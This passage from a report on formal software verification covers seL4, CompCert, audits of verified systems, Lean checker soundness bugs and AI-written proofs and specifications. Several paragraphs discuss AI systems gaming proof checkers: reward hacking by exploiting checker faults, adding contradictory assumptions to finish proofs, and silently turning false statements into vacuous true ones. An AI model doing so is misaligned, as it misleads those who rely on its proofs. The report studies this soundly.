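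seL4's confidentiality theorem has the same gap. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, which is faster than main memory. One program can fill a shared cache or leave it alone, and another can tell which by timing its own memory accesses. The two can therefore communicate even if the policy forbids it. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes an unfinished proof that seL4 can block such channels. The kernel would divide caches between programs where possible, and otherwise clear them and wait until a fixed time before switching. The Intel-type and Arm processors that researchers tested lacked some of the instructions this requires, but an experimental RISC-V processor now has them.

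Sison also points to a gap between the specification and the manual that application programmers read. For example, when a program asks the kernel to wait for a signal, the request ends only when another program sends the signal, and any number of unrelated system calls may happen in between. The existing proofs cover each call, but nobody had proved that together the calls have the effect the manual describes. Researchers who proved part of an application correct had to assume that they do.

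Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the proofs also cover only one processor core. Work on running a separate copy of the verified kernel on each core is still in progress.

### Keeping a proof current

A proof applies to one version of a program. Klein and colleagues found that the work of updating seL4's proof depended less on how much code changed than on how many invariants the change affected. Optimizing a small piece of code took little new proof work. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to prove. But adding a single-use right to reply to a message took 17% of the original proof effort, though it changed less than 5% of the code. The kernel now created and deleted access rights in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that many parts of the proof relied on.

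Proofcraft (2026), a company where Klein is chief scientist, reports three updates from this year:

- On June 1, it announced a more flexible scheduler for systems that use the confidentiality proof. Developers previously had to fix each component's periods of processor time for the life of the system. They can now load different schedules, for example with longer periods while the system starts up. Proofcraft changed the code and the proof together.
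- On June 29, it announced a proof of functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V processors. This version lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor under strict time limits. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use at most 2 microseconds in every 10.
- On August 21, it completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. It had already proved functional correctness and integrity there, so the full set of security proofs now covers this widely used design.

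These updates show that a large proof can be maintained for many years, but also that it can lag well behind the code. The seL4 team had proved confidentiality on 32-bit Arm by 2014, about 12 years before the 64-bit proof. Researchers published the design of the mixed-criticality version in 2018, but it remained unverified until June 2026. The new proof covers functional correctness on RISC-V, and Proofcraft is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm. A claim that "seL4 is verified" is therefore incomplete unless it names the version, the processor and the property proved.

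A proof is easier to carry over to changed code than a test record, which starts again from zero after a repair. Proof engineers can run the old proof on the new code, use the checker to find the steps that no longer work, and keep the rest. Much less of a proof about a neural network might survive retraining, because retraining isn't confined to one part of the network.

### What made the proofs possible

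seL4 and CompCert were both small programs. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much work. The program that runs a language model may be no longer than seL4, but a proof about the model's behavior also has to account for billions of learned numbers.

The engineers also designed both programs so that they could be proved correct. seL4 keeps interrupts mostly disabled and checks for them only at chosen points, so most operations run without interruption. Most system calls check all their arguments before changing anything, and the part that makes the changes can't fail. The programmers also avoided C features that are hard to reason about, such as "goto" statements. These choices reduced speed only a little. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles in seL4, compared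 with 206 in a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code for this task. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower on average than those compiled with GCC at its second optimization level.

Klein told Muehlhauser that it is too late to start verification once a program is finished, because engineers can then do little about serious problems. Developers usually have to analyze an AI model at that late stage, after it has been trained. They choose the model's overall structure and could also make ease of proof one of the goals of training, but ordinary language model training doesn't include that goal.

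A trained model has a precisely defined meaning. Its program performs additions, multiplications and a few other mathematical operations, which are easier to define than C. Computers round the results, and the rounding can depend on the order of the operations, but engineers can model that too. However, this definition determines only which numbers the model outputs, not whether the sentence they represent is true or whether following its advice would be dangerous.

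Engineers could write a specification for seL4 because a kernel mostly manages its own records, such as which program may use which part of memory. CompCert needed only a short specification because the source program already defines the correct behavior. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose language model, but narrower tasks can have one. For example, a model could replace CompCert's unverified register allocator, since the checker would reject any bad choice.

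Klein went further in the interview and argued that nobody can verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behavior, because nobody knows what it will do. His own team's integrity theorem is a counterexample to that general rule. The theorem places no restrictions on what a component computes, so it would apply to a language model running on seL4. If the policy and the proof's assumptions hold, the model can't change another component's memory without permission, however unexpected its behavior. But the theorem doesn't protect against a harmful message that the policy allows the model to send.

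## Audits: the bugs found in verified software

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert come with lists of assumptions, but the lists don't show how often those assumptions fail in practice. Outsiders have studied this by testing verified programs with the methods used to find bugs in ordinary ones.

### Testing compilers with random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program performs a long series of calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version had probably made a mistake.

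This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and lets the compiler choose among several behaviors in another 52 cases. Csmith has to keep all of these from affecting a program's result, because otherwise compilers could disagree without any of them being wrong.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

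CompCert was one of those compilers. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the unverified code that first processes the source program. One affected the test −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the test should always succeed, but CompCert's output treated it as false. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One processor instruction has a 16-bit field for an amount of memory, and CompCert generated the value −44,432 for it, which doesn't fit. The model's developers left out the limit because they expected the assembler, which runs next, to reject such values. It did, so neither bug produced a wrong program.

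The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes, although they had found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover C's integer conversions, partly because of their reports. The researchers spent about six processor-years testing the development version of early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors.

Comparing compilers can't reveal a mistake that all of them make, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason to worry about such shared mistakes. However, Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways. The clean result also covers only the parts of C that Csmith used, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

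### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even if messages get lost or a server crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reported 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with proofs. They spent more than eight months reading code and specifications, and checked each system for bugs they knew from other systems. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

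| Location | Bugs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An incorrect program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Two let incorrect programs pass, and one stopped the prover from running |
| Interface between the proved code and the network, disk and memory | 11 | Nine made servers crash or hang, and several caused wrong results or lost data |
| Proved protocol logic | 0 | None |

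One specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require servers to recognize repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, and if the server treats the duplicate as new, a request to add 1 to a counter may add 2. IronFleet's servers handled duplicates correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the safeguard off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include handling duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally expect servers to do this.

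The most alarming tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. It read the verifier's first message, which gave the number of errors found, but missed the second, which reported that the prover had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so the tool accepted any program, even one asserting that false is true. IronFleet's distribution triggered this bug because it combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which kept the prover from starting.

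A typical interface bug was in the code that Verdi used to save data. After every 1,000 events, the server wrote a snapshot of its data to disk and cleared its log of recent operations. But the unverified code erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between those steps lost the data. The verified logic was correct, but it relied on that data being on disk.

One of the 11 interface bugs involved verified code. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server had to list every request the other had missed. The verified function that built the list called itself once for each entry until it ran out of memory, which crashed the leading server. The proof didn't cover memory use. The absence of bugs in the proved logic therefore means that the logic was right, but the proved code could still crash.

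### A verified compression library

A similar audit in April 2026 examined lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written the program and its proof in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. One of the main theorems they proved is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

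*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the audit. The tester gave the code to an AI agent but first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105.8 million executions, and wrote 48 attack files based on known faults in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

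- **Archive reader:** Nobody had verified the code that opens ZIP files. It believed whatever size the file stated, so a 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program compares the stated size with the size of the file first.
- **Lean's runtime:** The runtime is the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24. If n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. This affected every version of Lean up to that time.

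The theorem doesn't rule out either crash, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed. An attacker can write a file that no compressor would produce.

### Bugs in the proof checker

In July and August 2026, people using AI models found a series of errors in Lean's core checker, which every Lean proof depends on. The seL4 and CompCert teams had considered such errors unlikely in the cores of their own proof checkers.

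These were soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes every result doubtful, because anything follows from a contradiction. Someone who can prove that 0 equals 1 can also prove that a program never crashes, even if it does.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Lean's proof checker accepted it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, explains why in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. When a new data type contains another type, the checker makes a simplified copy of the inner type. The copy left out any parameter that the inner type never used, so the checker never examined that parameter, and a proof could hide a malformed expression there. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

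The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did examine the hidden expression, but an unrelated bug made it accept it. Its developers had just fixed that bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

OpenAI's internal models then helped find more soundness bugs. The table lists the July bug and three reported in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for the August 21 release.

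| Fault in Lean's checker or runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| The checker skipped part of a type definition | Yes, but only an old version with an unrelated bug |
| The checker's answer to whether two expressions were equal could depend on earlier questions | No |
| The checker wrongly classified some malformed expressions instead of rejecting them | Yes |
| A 32-bit counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, which corrupted the checker's data | No |

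The same release replaced an old arithmetic library whose errors could also make Lean accept wrong results.

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported a different kind of error. A fault in how Lean extracts part of a text made a very short bogus proof appear marked as checked. As with IronFleet's build tool, the fault was in the software around the core checker, so it was not a soundness bug in the checker itself.

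These discoveries cast little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith. The July bug, for instance, could be triggered only by sending definitions directly to the core checker, bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares them. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the proof. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, it also rewards exploiting the checker's faults. One participant in a bet described in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) expects models to learn to exploit such faults, because reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat.

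### Checking a proof several times

On October 15, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command that rechecks a proof with the official checker and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A false proof now has to get past all five.

Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche's consistency proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a particular mathematical model, so if the proof's assumptions hold, con-leche can't accept a contradiction. This removes the risk of programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, the kind of mistake that caused most of the soundness bugs in the table. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official checker on Lean's main mathematics library.

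The proof of con-leche still relies on the set theory behind the model being consistent and on the official Lean checker having checked the proof correctly. The compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program could also contain faults. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A runtime fault that affects one version is unlikely to affect the other.

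The five checkers are not fully independent. Con-ron deliberately uses con-leche's algorithm, so it mainly protects against faults in compilers and runtimes. Lean4lean had the July bug too, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official checker. Nanoda's developer wrote it separately, but it still accepted one of the August proofs. Separately written programs failed together in a similar way in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Using five checkers is still much stronger than using one, particularly because con-leche's protection comes from a proof as well as from its differences from other checkers.

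Adding more proof checkers also doesn't show whether a theorem states what its users need, which is a particular concern when AI systems write the specifications. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that for many recent mathematical results nobody has run these tests systematically.

### How much credit the proofs deserve

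Almost all the bugs these audits found were in the trusted base or in code that no proof covered. One possible explanation is that the proofs had removed the others. Developers may also choose to prove the parts they understand best and leave out the parts where bugs are most common, such as code that handles files and networks. The surviving bugs would then be outside the proofs even if the proofs had removed few bugs.

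The compiler study is the best evidence against this alternative. Csmith found bugs in the optimization passes of every other compiler it tested, so these passes are not naturally free of bugs. CompCert's proof is the most plausible reason that Csmith found none in its passes.

The evidence from distributed systems is weaker. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at a year of bug reports for four mature systems without proofs. Only 12 of the 555 bugs in their sample were in the protocols, while 390 were in management tools and data storage, which are much more elaborate in mature systems than in the prototypes. A fairer comparison uses only communication, recovery, logging and the protocols themselves. The protocols had about a fifth of the 58 bugs in those four areas. If the verified systems had the same mix, 11 bugs in their servers would include no protocol bugs about 8% of the time. This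 calculation is rough, and the researchers warn against comparing bug counts directly. But they had searched specifically for protocol bugs, which makes the absence of any in the verified systems more convincing.

Jones (2017) made a different objection on a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that verification should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. The audits don't allow that comparison, because nobody spent the same effort testing and reviewing an unverified version of the same system.

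The audits also cover a small sample of one compiler, three research prototypes, one compression library and one proof checker, all chosen by people who expected to learn something from them. Fonseca and colleagues didn't search the operating system, the hardware or the verifier's core, so their results can't show how many faults those contain. The Lean bugs suggest that a verifier's core looks safer when nobody is searching it intensively.

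Audits also don't measure failure rates. Fuzzers create new inputs by altering earlier ones, so their runs are neither independent nor drawn from the operational profile. If they were both, the 105.8 million runs without a memory error in lean-zip's verified code would support, by the 3/n rule, a memory-error rate below about one in 35 million.

### Where a guarantee about AI would fail first

The audits suggest that if an AI system violates a property it was proven to have, the most likely cause will be a false assumption about the world, the users or the hardware. An error in the proof is less likely, because a computer can check every step of a proof but not whether its assumptions are true.

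The distributed systems depended on assumptions about networks, disks and memory. Engineers have worked with these for decades, yet specialists still made 11 mistakes in parts of the code that were typically only a few hundred lines long. A proof about a driverless car might need to assume how pedestrians move and how rain affects a camera. A proof about a language model's effects would need assumptions about what people will type and what they will do with the answers. Nobody has a specification for any of these as precise as a network protocol's documentation, so assumptions about them are more likely to be wrong.

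Developers can test many assumptions directly. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that concentrate on the code and tools around the proved part, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Some of the tests give the verifier a false claim to see whether it reports an error. They also deliberately damage the program and run the proof again. If the proof still passes after someone disables a safeguard, as it did for IronFleet, the specification doesn't require that safeguard. The same test would work for an AI system. If a safety proof still passes after someone replaces the trained model with a deliberately dangerous one, either the safety comes entirely from other parts of the system or the specification omits the danger.

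*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what the proof relies on. Assessors of an AI system could begin by testing what its proof relies on.

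## Cost records: from expert proofs to proofs written by AI

The audits suggest that a proof removes most bugs from the logic it covers, yet until 2026 very few programs had one, mainly because proofs took so much work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. At 230 working days a year, each person verified about two lines of C a day.

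CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The ratio is lower partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof checker's own language, which is easier to reason about than C. Mathematicians put similar effort into their computer-checked proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, a central result in algebra. It took six years and about 150,000 lines.

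Larger programs take more effort per line to verify. Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that proofs grew faster than the statements they prove, and Heiser's rule is that effort grows with the square of the specification's length. At seL4's effort per line, verifying a kernel with 10 million lines of code, which is smaller than Linux, would take about 23,000 person-years. If the specification grew in proportion to the code and Heiser's rule held, it would take about 26 million person-years.

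Engineers can avoid most of that growth by dividing a system into parts with separate specifications. They then have to prove that the parts fit together, and the seL4 team failed at this step when it tried to use CompCert. Even 23,000 person-years is far more work than anyone would fund, so verified programs stayed near ten thousand lines while ordinary systems reached tens of millions.

Besides cost, the lack of a specification can prevent verification. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds (2025) distinguishes difficult things from expensive ones. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it produces a verified version of the compiler GCC within a year. He thinks enough mathematicians could do it, because CompCert's developers have already shown how. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser, the mathematicians would not know what to prove, because nobody has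 precisely defined correct behavior for a browser.

Dodds observes that the famous successes of formal verification are all in a few areas, such as compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptography. Specifications in these areas tend to be mathematically simple and stable, and the people who build and use the systems agree on them. If he is right, cheaper proofs would make it feasible to verify GCC but would help little with verifying a browser.

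### How the price fell

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models would change the economics of verification by writing the proofs. By autumn 2026, they were writing proofs on a large scale.

| Proof | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, functional correctness | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| Feit-Thompson theorem | 150,000 lines | Six years |
| A theorem in financial mathematics, written by Claude | Over 100,000 lines | Three weeks |
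| Signal's messaging protocol, written by Google DeepMind's agents | 6.5 million lines | Four weeks |

The third row comes from *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026). Traytel gave Anthropic's Claude models a recent paper by his cousin and asked them to turn its main result into a proof for Isabelle, the proof checker that the seL4 team also used. He describes himself as clueless about the subject. He mostly just encouraged the models to keep going, and occasionally suggested that they look in an existing library of proofs.

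These rows overstate the improvement. The AI projects' times are in calendar weeks and don't account for the number of people or the computing cost, and an AI model may need many more lines than an expert to prove the same thing. A fair comparison would need the time and cost of the same proof with and without AI.

#### No crashes in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude proved that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if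 something the programmers expect to be true is false.

Each library in OSS-Fuzz already had small test programs that pass byte strings from the fuzzer to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem converted these programs into formal statements about all inputs up to the size limit. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Nobody had to write a new specification for each library, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them. Having a shared specification was probably as important to making the project possible as the low cost of the proofs.

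The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so these proofs are much longer relative to program size than seL4's. They also establish far less. seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, but a library could satisfy the no-crash theorem even if it returned the wrong answer to every request.

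Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. If a program can crash, the theorem is false and cannot be proved, so a failed attempt can lead to the bug. One of these bugs was a security vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs could make the library write past the end of a memory buffer.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests:

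- **Entry points:** The proofs cover 239 test programs. When Carlini and colleagues tested about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, they counted about 7,000 such entry points, so the proofs cover roughly 3% of them. Functions that the 239 programs never call have no guarantee.
- **Machine:** The theorems are about a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on Intel-type or Arm processors, with a different version of the standard C library.

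Fixes to the source code help everyone who uses the libraries, but the theorems apply only to the RISC-V binaries. Users of those binaries don't have to trust a compiler, because the proofs cover the compiler's output.

Another group is working on Intel-type processors, which are the kind people commonly use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering complete runs of a program with the usual C library. The project had started only about six weeks before the announcement. Even a simple program is complicated on these processors. Its startup code compares two pieces of text with a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The theorem also assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash before the program's main part begins.

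#### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, proved a richer set of properties of a single program, libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three parts. An AI agent, guided by people, writes the specifications. A formal model defines what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does. A team of other agents then writes proofs, which count only if Lean's core checker accepts them as proofs of the approved specification. The proving agents therefore can't make their task easier by changing the theorem.

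Signal's protocol starts with a handshake, in which two phones agree on a secret key, and then keeps replacing the key during the conversation. The proofs establish four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker can't learn the first key.
- **Authentication:** a message comes from the person it appears to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
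- **Post-compromise security:** the conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft.

Cryptographers had long proved properties like these about protocols on paper, but a program can implement a secure protocol incorrectly. These were the first proofs to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. They leave out key generation and assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated one of the security theorems. IronFleet's specification failed a similar test when Fonseca and colleagues disabled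 a safeguard and the proof still passed.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof. The trusted part is 0.4% of the total, but it is three times as long as the seL4 kernel. Some of it, such as the processor model, can be reused for other programs, so later projects would have less new material to review.

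### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification could never give programs the certainty of mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a published theorem by reading its proof, looking for gaps, explaining it to students, finding simpler versions and using the result in their own work. Proofs about programs are long and tedious, and each one concerns a single program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected that nobody would want to read or use them, so errors in them would go unnoticed.

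They were right that people would not read the proofs. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about 90 working years to read the proofs about the 123 libraries. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) returns to their paper because engineers have become enthusiastic about verification again, largely thanks to AI. He notes that AI also increases the need for verification, since people understand less of the code that agents write for them.

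The usual reply is that a small program can check every step, so no person has to. Kleppmann adds that this makes proofs an unusually good task for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model tries again. Lean accepted false proofs in the summer of 2026, so he was too confident in considering it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. A developer can reduce this risk by running several checkers, as Lean now does.

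The clearest success for this reply is in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accept it. Mathematicians can rely on the result without reading the proof because the hypothesis is short and they have agreed on its meaning for generations, so they need to check only that the formal statement matches it.

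That last check still matters. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files that OpenAI published with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. The proofs in those files could all be valid, and the checker could not detect the mismatch, because the paper was not part of its input.

So the 1979 objection still applies to the specification. Keles points out that a social process used to check this part. People assumed that the theorems proved about seL4 and CompCert were worth proving, because researchers would not have risked years of work and their reputations on trivial ones. Other experts reviewed the definitions and built further systems on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. Experts can't review all those specifications with the same care, and because proofs now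 take much less effort, a proof is no longer a sign that someone thought hard about what to prove.

### How well AI writes specifications

If people can't write or review enough specifications, developers will be tempted to let AI write those too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence on how well this works. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the answer, but the studies they cite come from other groups.

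SysMoBench, one of these studies, tested models on writing formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions were almost always grammatically correct, but only around 46% conformed to the code. When Claude described how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's algorithm. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. In another case, a model described servers as keeping old votes, which the real program overwrites.

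A second study tested an agent on graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of the agent's formal statements as well-formed, but only 60.5% of its statements were faithful to the original. A third study found that specifications written by models omitted assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges caught most of these failures but missed a quarter.

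#### A false claim with a valid proof

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The input is a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, so the correct answer is 45. A faithful translation of the step would also be false, so no proof of it should exist.

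The model translated the step as follows:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

The translation requires x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so 3ˣ can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. This excludes the equation's actual solution, which is about x = 1.46. A statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, because there is no case where A holds and B fails. The translated statement is therefore true, and it would still be true with 45 or any other number in place of 51. A prover can derive it from the impossible assumption, and every checker will correctly accept the proof.

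The same mistake in a software proof could be dangerous. Suppose a theorem says that a program never crashes on any file whose length field is both below 10 and above 20. The proof would be valid but would give no protection, because no such file exists. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to add such contradictory assumptions, even if nobody intends it to.

Developers can catch this mistake by requiring a second proof that at least one case satisfies the assumptions. No such proof is possible in the example. This check helps less when the assumptions can be satisfied but are too narrow, as when a theorem covers only files smaller than the ones people use. Someone who knows how people use the program still has to notice that problem.

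All the models in FaithformBench that had extra training for such translations made silent corrections of this kind. The models that translated correct statements best made these corrections most often. A developer who chose a model by its score on correct statements could therefore end up with the one most likely to hide an error.

#### People make the same mistakes

These results don't show that people would do better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with specifications written by people. AI agents had to write their own specification for each problem and prove it equivalent to the human one, or explain why they could not. Of the 161 human specifications, 80 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every one of these findings. In 13 other problems, the English description had more than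 one reasonable meaning.

The best agent wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. The agents judged the specifications' validity themselves, although the researchers inspected the best agent's work.

| Task | Passed the automatic check | Matched what people meant |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a real distributed system | Nearly 100% | About 46% |
| Translate graduate-level mathematics | 89.5% | 60.5% |
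| State the theorem of an AI-written mathematics paper | 100% | About 87% |
| Specify a short function, best agent | 100% | Up to 98.8% |

The studies used different models and standards, so the rows don't form a ranking. But the gap between the top and bottom rows is plausible. A short function comes with a few sentences that describe nearly everything it should do. A distributed system has thousands of details that matter, and a model can substitute a textbook version from its training data.

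Sosso and colleagues' audit also shows that cheap proofs can help people check specifications. A developer could have two specifications written separately and ask an agent to prove them equivalent. If the proof fails, the developer learns which case the two treat differently and can decide what should happen. This check would miss any misunderstandings that both specifications share, and the experiments on separately written programs suggest that these are common.

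### Proofs for the software around a model

Much of the software around an AI model belongs to Dodds's "merely expensive" category. A company that runs a language model needs code that isolates the model from other systems, checks its permissions, encrypts its parameters and reads the files that users upload. People can say fairly precisely what such code must do, and several components resemble programs that already have proofs. Only a few projects could afford to write such proofs until recently, but a developer can now reasonably expect to prove important properties of components like these in weeks.

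Cheaper proofs should also be easier to keep up to date than seL4's, some of which lagged years behind the code. If agents can update a proof within days of a code change, a developer could require a valid proof for every release. The 2026 projects do not yet show that agents can do this, because each proved properties of particular versions and none has a long record of updates.

The model's behavior is closer to Dodds's web browser. Suppose a developer used the same method as Anthropic and Theorem on the program that runs a language model, and proved that no prompt under 64 MB can crash it. This would be useful, since an attacker could no longer use a prompt to corrupt the server's memory. But the theorem would hold for any parameter values the program handled safely. It would apply equally to a model that gave sound medical advice and one that recommended fatal doses, because the program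 would exit normally in both cases. Even with a thousandfold drop in the price of proofs, the developer would still need a formal definition of dangerous advice to rule out the second model.

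## Proofs about trained networks and their behavior

Researchers have also proved theorems about the numbers a network learns in training. Each theorem has a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for every input in that set.

The most common kind is local robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image, already correct, stays the same however the brightness values change within a small limit. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can move by up to 2 steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255, the image has 5³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 2,100 digits, and the proof has to cover them all together.

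### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range through the network's calculations instead of a single number. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, and three neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x + y)

h₂ = max(0, x − y)

s = h₁ − h₂

The hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ use the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a car brakes whenever the output s is positive. At x = 2 and y = 1, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and s is 2, so the car brakes. Its engineers want to prove that it still brakes if the sensor readings x and y are both slightly wrong.

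| Quantity | Readings off by up to 0.25 | Readings off by up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| y | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁ | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.2 |
| s, by interval bounds | 1 to 3 | −0.4 to 4.2 |
| s, true range | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

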